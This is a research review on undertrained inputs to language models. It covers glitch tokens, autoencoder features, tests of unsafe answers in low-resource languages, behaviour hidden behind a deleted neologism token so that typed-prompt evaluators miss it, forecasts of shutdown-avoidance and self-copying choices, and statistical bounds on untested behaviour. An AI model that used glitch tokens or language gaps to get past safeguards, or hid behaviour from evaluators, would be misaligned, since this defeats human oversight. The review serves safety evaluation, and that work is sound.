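Every step except the last could produce false alarms. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit the model's behaviour. A feature with a clear description may therefore not be a unit the model uses. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features, so it would be wise to train several and keep only the rare features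 that recur.

Amplifying a feature by adding a large multiple of its direction can push the network into a state that no real text would produce, as can doing the same with any other direction, in which case strange answers would show only that the model fails when someone interferes with it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that this problem makes steering with single features unreliable whenever a concept is spread over a curved surface, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that steering with autoencoder features can outperform simple alternatives. A fair test would amplify rare features, common features and random directions by the same amount and check whether the rare features have worse effects.

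How strongly a feature activates is also a poor guide to its influence. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that had the largest effect when switched off. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects but was only the 70th most active.

### Neurons that track token frequency

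Individual neurons provide evidence about how models treat rare tokens that does not depend on an autoencoder. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues discovered neurons in the final layer that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in text (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

If such a neuron adds a log F to the score of a token with frequency F, it multiplies the token's probability by F^a, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If two tokens have otherwise equal scores but one is a million times as common, a = 0.1 makes the common token about four times as likely as the rare one, and a = −0.1 makes the rare token about four times as likely as the common one.

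Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in Pythia 410M by fixing one neuron at a time to its average value and measuring how the predictions changed. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions were to the overall frequencies of tokens in text. This is a sensible default because a common word is the best guess when the context doesn't help.

For undertrained tokens, it adds to the effect of training on the unembeddings, which already lowers the scores of tokens that never occur. A model whose predictions are uncertain after a glitch token should tend to answer with common words. This can only be a partial explanation, because davinci-instruct-beta sometimes answered one glitch token with another.

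Other neurons have an unusually large influence on the prediction of rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, found that these neurons develop gradually during training and tend to be active together. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that they are spread through the network, not gathered in a separate module, and that common tokens have no equivalent of the small group with the strongest influence. A neuron can specialise only in predicting tokens that occurred in training, so these studies concern uncommon tokens, not tokens absent from training.

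## Safety tests on undertrained inputs

Models give more unsafe answers to harmful requests that contain glitch tokens than to the same text split into better-trained tokens. Many models are also less safe in languages that their safety training barely covered, although some are less safe in English. Researchers measure both effects with the unsafe-output rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives an answer judged harmful.

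### Harmful requests with glitch tokens

Tang and colleagues report the highest published unsafe-output rate in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, the study that introduced GlitchQuiz. The rate averaged 96.36% across the models they evaluated and fell to 2.87% after they edited the tokens' embeddings with GlitchEdit. The risk carried over between model families and tokenizers, and to commercial systems and moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. The team reported its findings to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

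*GlitchPatch*, by mostly the same team, repeated the test on three open models and found a far lower rate of unsafe outputs. Tang and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a glitch token drawn at random from that model's list. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers. The rates were as follows.

| Model | Original tokens | After GlitchEdit | After GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
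| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Mean | 23.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

With 1,000 prompts per model, chance would normally shift a rate by no more than about three percentage points, so the fall after repair is too large to be chance. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 answers. Errors on the other 7% could account for much of the 6.1% that remained after GlitchPatch, but they are unlikely to explain the 17-point drop unless the judge was harsher on answers to glitch tokens.

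The answers were also limited to 64 tokens, or about 50 words, which is enough to show whether a model starts to help but rarely enough for complete instructions. The rates are therefore a better measure of how often models comply than of how dangerous their answers are.

### Why one rate is 96% and the other 23%

The gap is probably due mainly to the choice of tokens. The later test drew at random from all tokens that fail GlitchQuiz, including common tokens whose characters the model merely miscounts. The earlier study attributes its results to "straightforward exploitation methods", which suggests that its rate reflects what an attacker can achieve with effective tokens.

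Both rates could then be true of the same model. Suppose 22% of a model's glitch tokens lead to unsafe answers 96% of the time and the rest do so 3% of the time. Glitch tokens drawn at random would lead to unsafe answers about 23% of the time (0.22 × 96% + 0.78 × 3%), while an attacker who used only the first group would succeed 96% of the time.

Repeated attempts could have a similar effect. If a random token succeeds 23.4% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.766¹², which is also about 96%. These calculations show that the two results are compatible, but not how the earlier study reached its figure.

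The choice of models explains less of the gap, because even the least safe of the three later models reached only 30.9%. A different judge could also contribute, but its definition of harm would have to be much broader to account for 73 points.

GlitchEdit removed 97% of the unsafe outputs in the first study but only 62% in the second, which is another sign that the tests differed. The first set of tokens may have been easier to repair, or the team may have tuned GlitchEdit on the same tokens they used to test it.

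### The missing control

Neither rate shows how much the glitch tokens contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same models on the same harmful requests without the tokens. The *GlitchPatch* study reports no such test, and the abstract of *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* gives rates only before and after repair. If Mistral gave unsafe answers to 25% of the requests without glitch tokens, the tokens would account for only about six points of its 30.9% rate, but if it did so for 2%, they would account for nearly all of it.

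A second control would replace the glitch token with an ordinary one, since any irrelevant addition might disturb a model. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that many tokens very common in training can also lead to harmful answers.

The fall after repair is still useful evidence. GlitchPatch changes only the tokens that encode each request, not its text, so the strange string alone cannot explain the higher rate. But under the four repair methods, reading a token correctly and refusing a harmful request do not always recover together. The second column below gives each method's repair rate, averaged over the three models.

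| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe-output rate | Fall from 23.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% | 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% | 62% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% | 33% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% | 74% |

GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit but removed only about half as many unsafe outputs. If misreading the tokens were the only cause of these outputs, GlitchCleaner should have removed more of them. Tang and colleagues point out that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly, which may explain its advantage. Something in a token's vector besides information about its spelling seems to affect whether the model refuses.

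Undertraining is a less likely explanation for reports that the same string can lead to unsafe answers in models with different tokenizers. A string that is a single rare token in one vocabulary is usually split into several common tokens in another, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" was when ChatGPT changed tokenizers. If the string still leads to unsafe answers when split this way, the cause must be the text itself or its effect on the request. The exception is related vocabularies, which can share rare tokens. Llama 3 and Qwen, for example, inherited many from GPT-4's vocabulary.

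### Languages with little safety training

Studies of low-resource languages, which have little training text available, usually include the control that the glitch-token tests lack. Researchers translate a harmful request and compare the model's answers with its answers to the English original.

Early tests found that models were less safe in low-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe requests into low-resource languages, which raised the rate at which the requests got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource ones to produce harmful content, even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards.

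More recent tests find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the model's English answers were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages were. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Most of the unsafe answers came from the 25 requests that came with some context. Outside English, the model answered 19% of these unsafely, compared with 4% of the 50 standard requests.

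Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 translated prompts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The result also holds in a simpler test that compares one language at a time with English. If language made no difference, a request that got an unsafe answer in only one of the two languages would be equally likely to get it in either. In the Tagalog comparison, all five such requests got the unsafe answer in Tagalog, and the chance of that is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. In the Swahili comparison, all eight got it in Swahili, and the chance is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%.

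A more serious doubt is whether the judge, a small classifier, was accurate, since no native speaker checked its verdicts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes and offices tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. An automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. They disagreed most often when the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Automated judges may therefore undercount harmful answers in some languages.

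Human evaluators judged both models to be within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. The rate of acceptable answers averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. The gap was larger for attempts to override the model's instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. A shortage of pre-training text is unlikely to be the cause in Japanese, which has a great deal of it. The Japanese result is consistent with the models knowing the language well but having less thorough safety training in it than in English.

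### When English is the less safe language

A larger study contradicts the simple rule that less training means less safety. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million answers from models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They used 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages and ran each prompt ten times. To separate the causes of an unsafe answer, they adapted a formula from educational testing:

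P(safe) = σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For model j, θⱼ is its general safety and δⱼL is how much safer or less safe it is in language L. For prompt i, βᵢ is its difficulty in English and αᵢ is how sharply it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. For language L, γL is its general difficulty and τᵢL is any extra difficulty prompt i has in that language.

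Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has α = 1 and β = 0. In English the other terms are zero, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In another language, suppose δ = −0.3, γ = 0.5 and τ = 1.2. The bracket becomes 1.7 − 1.7 = 0, and the chance of a safe answer drops to 50%. The unsafe-output rate alone would show that safety fell, but not that this particular prompt caused most of the fall.

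GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work predicts. But 22 of the 61 model configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in low-resource languages. Grok's rate of unsafe answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same reversal. The reversal is less widespread than these numbers suggest, because the 61 configurations are only 16 models run at different settings, and 16 of the 22 are versions of Grok.

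An answer in Bengali might be safe only because the model did not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found that only 2.2% of its answers reflected incomprehension. Correcting for these answers changed the rates by less than one point. Poor translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values.

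Models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse other kinds too, which suggests that refusal relies on a shared mechanism. If an unusual input fails to activate that mechanism, the model may lose its protection against many harms at once. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where the same prompt more often got a safe answer in one run and an unsafe answer in another. Tests that run each prompt only once, as the joint government test did, can miss this inconsistency.

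*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked inside several models for a refusal mechanism shared across languages, using prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that they produce in English. Literal translations and versions adapted to local culture had very similar internal representations (cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996). According to the study, this suggests that the models understand the harmful content but do not connect it to refusal.

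The weak refusal signal is good evidence that safety training did not carry over to these inputs. The similarity scores are weaker evidence of understanding, because they only compare two versions of a prompt. A model that understood neither version could still represent them similarly, especially since internal vectors tend to point in roughly the same direction.

Thin training coverage can also make a model refuse too much. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts. The same prompt got the same safety verdict across languages in only 12.8% of cases, but the models may be more consistent than this figure suggests. If agreement means that all twelve verdicts match, and each language independently gives the usual verdict 84% of the time, all twelve would give it in only about 12%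 of cases (0.84¹²).

### Harmful behaviour tied to a new token

Two experiments from 2026 deliberately tied unwanted behaviour to a new token. They built on the finding that a model trained to give bad advice on one subject, such as dangerous sports, can become misaligned in unrelated conversations. Developers may still want to use such data because it also teaches the model something useful.

One existing remedy, inoculation prompting, places an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." before every harmful example in training. The model associates the behaviour with the instruction and shows much less of it when the instruction is absent. Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6. Because the instruction is in English, however, anyone can type it and bring the behaviour back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaced the instruction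 with a token that users cannot type.

1. **Create the token.** They added a vocabulary entry to a finished model and trained only its embedding and unembedding, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the harmful trait. The token came to work as a name for the trait.
2. **Train the model on the harmful examples.** The new token served as the whole system prompt for these examples. Half of the training pairs were clean examples without it.
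3. **Delete the token's vectors before release.** The tokenizer splits anything a user types into the remaining entries, so no typed text can produce the deleted one.

The tests used versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 27 to 32 billion parameters. When Qwen was trained on sports advice, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a version of ordinary inoculation and 0.1% of the time after the new method. For sports and finance, the most effective of 21 typed prompts raised the score for dangerous advice at most 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. None of about 1,040 typed prompts brought the model's internal activity close to the state that the token produces.

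When Africa and Holmes put the token's vectors back, the models preferred reckless answers again, so the behaviour was still there. An evaluator with access only to typed prompts could have tested the sports and finance models thoroughly and found almost no sign of it.

Hiding the behaviour did not always work. For medical advice, some typed prompts brought it back. An automated search using the model's weights restored it in Gemma nearly as much as after ordinary inoculation and in OLMo about half as much, but did not restore it in Qwen. The method also failed to contain harassment and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The sycophancy appeared without any trigger, even though typed prompts could not reach the token's internal state.

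When the new token had a random vector instead of a trained one, the behaviour was much easier to reach. In Qwen, the single letter "z" as a system prompt was enough. Isolating the behaviour took deliberate training of the token and then of the model, so an ordinary vocabulary gap is unlikely to hide a whole pattern of behaviour this well by accident.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give a new token its meaning earlier in training. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, which the new token marks, and normally outside it. After teaching the model to chat, they trained it to give risky advice in that mode, then tested it without the token.

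| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Misalignment in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no earlier quarantine training | 49% | 41% |
| Plain prompt | 21% | 17% |
| "You are an AI assistant in sandbox mode." | 38% | 27% |
| The same, with "simulation" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, with "quarantine" | 51% | 37% |

The last four rows are for the model with quarantine training. None of these prompts contained the new token, yet the ordinary word "quarantine" fully restored the risky advice. Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 2% or less, so the words alone did not cause the behaviour. The method also worked poorly on a smaller model from the same family, had mixed results on a larger one, and did not outperform ordinary inoculation prompting.

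In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for giving risky advice while also following detailed formatting instructions. Afterwards, the models were more misaligned when a test question included such instructions, even without the token. Nobody had chosen the format as a trigger, so this is the closest of these results to a region that arises by accident. An evaluation with only plain questions would have underestimated the misalignment.

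The models received thousands of examples of how to behave in these regions, so the regions are more untested than undertrained. The experiments show that a small region can contain behaviour that tests elsewhere do not reveal, though not that released models have such regions. The two papers share an author, David Africa, so they are not fully independent.

### Failure, lost safety training or a misaligned aim

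Plain failure has by far the most evidence. In the *GlitchPatch* study, most glitch tokens caused errors in practical tasks, and many earlier studies found the same kind of misreading. Plain failure also occurs in safety tests. The joint government exercise recorded more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in better-resourced languages. Such answers are useless and sometimes misleading, but they are not a sign that the model has started to disregard a rule.

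Moderate evidence suggests that models can lose the effect of their safety training while keeping their abilities. The language studies support this best because they compare the same requests across languages. The weak refusal signals in African languages suggest a cause, but the reversal in Grok shows that coverage is not the only factor. For glitch tokens, the evidence is the fall after repair. Models usually understand the words around a glitch token, so they probably understood most of the harmful requests, but one misread word could still hide what makes a request dangerous. The Opus 5 glitch adds little evidence because nobody tested it with a control.

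No published test has found a coherent misaligned aim that arose from an accidental gap in training. The poems about " petertodd" shared a grim mood, and the hostile replies from Opus 5 contradicted one another. The experiments with new tokens produced broader misbehaviour, but the researchers induced it by training the models on harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues asked models about their goals and offered them a chance to copy their weights. However, their overall rate averages these tests with others, such as compliance with forbidden requests, so it cannot show that a model pursued one aim across situations. Few safety tests of accidental gaps have looked for such an aim, so the lack of findings is only weak evidence that none exists.

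### Whether anyone meets these inputs

A sceptic can reasonably object that undertrained inputs matter little because people rarely use them. Glitch tokens were rare in the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues checked, and replacing them seldom changed a result. Most users also never make harmful requests, so a higher rate of unsafe outputs on those requests would not affect them.

Glitch tokens occurred in 0.6% of school mathematics problems but 7.6% of programming problems, which contain function and variable names. An AI agent that works on software reads many files in a single task. If each file had the same 7.6% chance of containing a glitch token, an agent that read 50 files would encounter at least one with probability 1 − 0.924⁵⁰, or about 98%.

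A model can encounter a glitch token without failing because of it. Replacing the glitch tokens in 101 of the programming problems changed no outcomes. Agents are at risk mainly in tasks that require them to reproduce an unusual name exactly, where the risk is that they fail the task rather than behave unsafely.

The objection has less force for attackers, who choose their inputs and can try many. Even Llama 3.1 70B, the safest of the three models, gave an unsafe answer to about one in six requests with a randomly chosen glitch token. The objection does not apply to languages that were rare in safety training, because prompts in those languages are ordinary questions for the people who speak them. The 12 languages in *IndicSafe* have more than 1.2 billion speakers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN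 and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can be less effective in such languages and in prompts that mix languages.

Glitch tokens get less attention in routine testing. garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, has a test with 100 potential glitch tokens, but the test is off by default.

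## Statistical theory of behaviour that tests do not sample

A model can pass every test in a large evaluation and still behave badly on inputs that the evaluation did not contain. Statistical theory can put an upper bound on the failure rate of a model that passed every test, estimate how much of the model's use the tests did not cover, and sometimes predict failures that nobody has observed. These bounds, estimates and predictions depend on how closely the test inputs resemble the inputs the model later receives, and the resemblance is often poor for undertrained regions.

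### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance that the model passes every test is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

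After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300,000. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the same distribution of inputs as later use. Suppose prompts in one language make up 1% of use but none of the tests, and the model fails on 10% of those prompts. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses, and no number of tests in other languages would reveal the failures in that language.

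Even when the tests match later use perfectly, the limit applies to the average over all inputs, not to each kind of input. If one prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that the model always fails on, 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of including no such prompt, while a billion uses would include about 10,000.

A test samples answers as well as prompts, because models normally choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer, but 74.0% got at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness. For OLMo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

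An automated judge scored these answers, and even a very accurate judge makes mistakes over 10,000 attempts. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of completely safe requests would appear to have produced harm at least once. OLMo's share was only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge made fewer false alarms than that. False alarms could still account for part of the increase in every model.

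### The chance of meeting a rare token

The same arithmetic shows how unlikely an evaluation is to contain a particular rare token. Suppose a token makes up one in ten million of the tokens that users send. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each has 200,000 tokens, so it has about a 2% chance of containing the rare one. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 30 million tokens, or 150,000 prompts.

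A token this rare need not be undertrained, because at the same frequency it would occur a million times in ten trillion tokens of training text. A token that occurred only 100 times in that text would be expected to appear about 0.000002 times in the evaluation.

A vocabulary has many rare tokens, so an evaluation is more likely to contain at least one of them than any particular one. Even so, when Tang and colleagues checked the 3,164 questions in four benchmarks, on average only 1.9% contained a glitch token, although these tokens made up 14.88% of the vocabulary entries. The share was 2.7% for MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, and 1.4% for ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions.

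These four benchmarks test very few of the listed glitch tokens. The average model had about 26,500 glitch tokens, and about 60 benchmark questions contained one. If each of those questions contained a different glitch token, the benchmarks together would have covered about 0.2% of them. They probably cover an even smaller share of the severely undertrained tokens, because the list also includes common tokens that the models merely misspell or miscount.

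### The Good–Turing estimate

For kinds of prompt, unlike tokens, nobody has a complete list to compare with the tests. The Good–Turing estimate can still indicate how much is missing. If K₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in a sample of n items, then

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ K₁ / n

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) gives the history. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the method that Good later forgot.

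If n + 1 items are drawn at random, the chance that the last is of a new kind equals the expected share of items in the whole sample whose kind occurs exactly once. This follows from symmetry. The last item is new exactly when no earlier item is of the same kind, so that its kind occurs once in the sample. Because the items come in random order, the last is as likely as any other to be one of these single occurrences.

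The same result follows from algebra, as *Forking* (2026) shows. If kind y has probability p_y, the chance that n draws miss it and the next draw finds it is p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives

Σ p_y (1 − p_y)ⁿ = E[K₁(n + 1)] / (n + 1)

where K₁(n + 1) is the number of kinds that occur once in n + 1 draws. In practice, people use the count from the n items they have, which makes little difference when n is large.

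Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 user prompts by the kind of situation they describe and finds 300 kinds that occur only once. The chance that the next prompt belongs to a kind missing from the sample is about 300/10,000, or 3%. In a million later prompts, about 30,000 would belong to kinds the developer has never examined.

If the model passed all 10,000 tests, the rule of three implies that failures make up at most about 0.03% of use. Even if all of them fell in the unseen 3%, the model would fail on only about 1% of it. But it could still fail every time on one very rare kind of use within that 3%.

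The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the prompts. If every distinct text counts as a separate kind, nearly all long prompts occur once, and the estimated unseen share is close to 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the estimate to judge how much repeated sampling has missed, notes that grouping by wording also makes the unseen share look too large, though to a lesser degree, because it counts paraphrases separately. Broad categories make the share look too small. A category called "programming questions", for example, would count a common request and one that contains an undertrained variable name as the same kind.

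The estimate also does not identify which kinds of input are missing or predict how the model will behave on them. It can show a developer that an evaluation is too narrow, provided the sample comes from real use rather than a benchmark.

### Errors on facts seen once

In one special case, the number of facts that occur only once in the training data does predict how a model behaves on facts it has never seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this number to set a lower limit on how often a base model states falsehoods.

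The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next question concerns a fact absent from training is roughly the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once. The model can only guess the answer, and a guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. Pre-training also teaches the model to give a definite answer about as often as its training text does, so it cannot avoid errors by always saying it does not know.

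With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question occurs exactly once with a definite answer, and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often statements to which the model assigns a fairly high probability appear in the training text and in the model's output, and it is zero if the two frequencies match.

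Suppose 20% of birthday examples concern a fact that occurs only once, and δ is zero. With 100 million examples, the lower limit on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With a million examples, it drops to about 8%. With 10,000, the third term alone is 0.90, so the limit is negative, which makes it uninformative. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays in this case, but that figure is a good approximation only for very large datasets.

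For large datasets, this lower limit can't be much higher. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), describes a calibrated algorithm that memorises the training facts and invents others at random, and whose error rate stays close to the share of facts seen once. *Innovation* (2026) derives a different lower limit from how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. If few of the possible statements outside the training data are true, most of the new statements the model produces must be false.

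The result applies only to base models. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, which breaks the calibration that the proof requires. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

The theory also predicts only plain failure. Its lower limit on errors holds because the missing answers follow no pattern. Whether to refuse a dangerous request does follow a pattern, so a model can behave correctly in a situation absent from its training. The share of situations that occurred once in training therefore sets no minimum on unsafe answers. A token that never occurred in training is an intermediate case, because its spelling is close to an arbitrary fact but the surrounding text may reveal its meaning.

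### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has never led to a harmful answer may have come close to doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures in a larger set of prompts. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

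ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

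Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts suggests that one in 100 scores above −1.9 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the threshold by 0.4, so one prompt in 100,000 should score above −0.7. Converting these scores back to probabilities gives the following forecast.

| One prompt in | Score | Chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
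| 100 | −1.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.1 | 5% |
| 100,000 | −0.7 | 13% |

The last two rows are beyond the test set, which contained no prompt with more than about a 1% risk.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured risk as the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

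But some forecasts were very inaccurate. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method also worked for misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 where no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The questions were invented, and the model's answers may differ from what it would do as an agent.

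The forecast cannot account for behaviour from a region with no samples, because it extrapolates a line from the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest later ones. Suppose the example above also includes a kind of prompt that makes up one in 20,000 of the total and always causes the behaviour. There is a 95% chance that the 1,000 tests include no such prompt, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts then stays at 13%. But 100,000 prompts would include about five of this kind, and each would cause the behaviour.

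In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove that a missing kind of input biases the forecast of risk downwards. They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest risk among 2,050 others, so the method can fail even over a short extrapolation.

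They argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare behaviour well. They therefore train the model so that its highest risks fall on the line used for the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple maze-like world with rare traps. The training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small part for making the forecast and a large part for checking it. The full set must therefore still include examples of the rare kind, and a region that nobody has thought of would be missing from both parts.

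### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from a formal description of the possible inputs instead of a set of real prompts. They ask how often a model M would choose a particular token t if its inputs x came from a distribution D:

Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

They tested three small models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of artificial input, such as random Python tokens that end in a colon. They measured token probabilities on about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no input that produced the target token.

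The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from another distribution q that makes the target more likely, and corrects for the change:

Pr(M(x) = t) = E[ (p(x) / q(x)) · 1(M(x) = t) ], with x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the probability of the input under D, and the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose every input that produces t is 100,000 times as likely under q as under D. If 50 of 1,000 draws from q produce t, the estimate is 50/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in two million. Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to make q favour input tokens that raise the target's score.

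The second approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of the target t without finding an input that produces it. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's activations just before the output for n ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b, as if the two parts varied independently, and counts how many combinations would produce t. Suppose the model outputs t only if a + b exceeds 10, and two inputs give (6, 1) and (2, 5). Neither input produces t, but the first a and the second b add to 11, so one of the four combinations does. With 65,536 records there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate very small probabilities.

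Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But the comparison corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without that correction. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. In each round, it keeps the internal states closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. It then multiplies the shares kept in each round, so six rounds that each keep a tenth give an estimate of one in a million.

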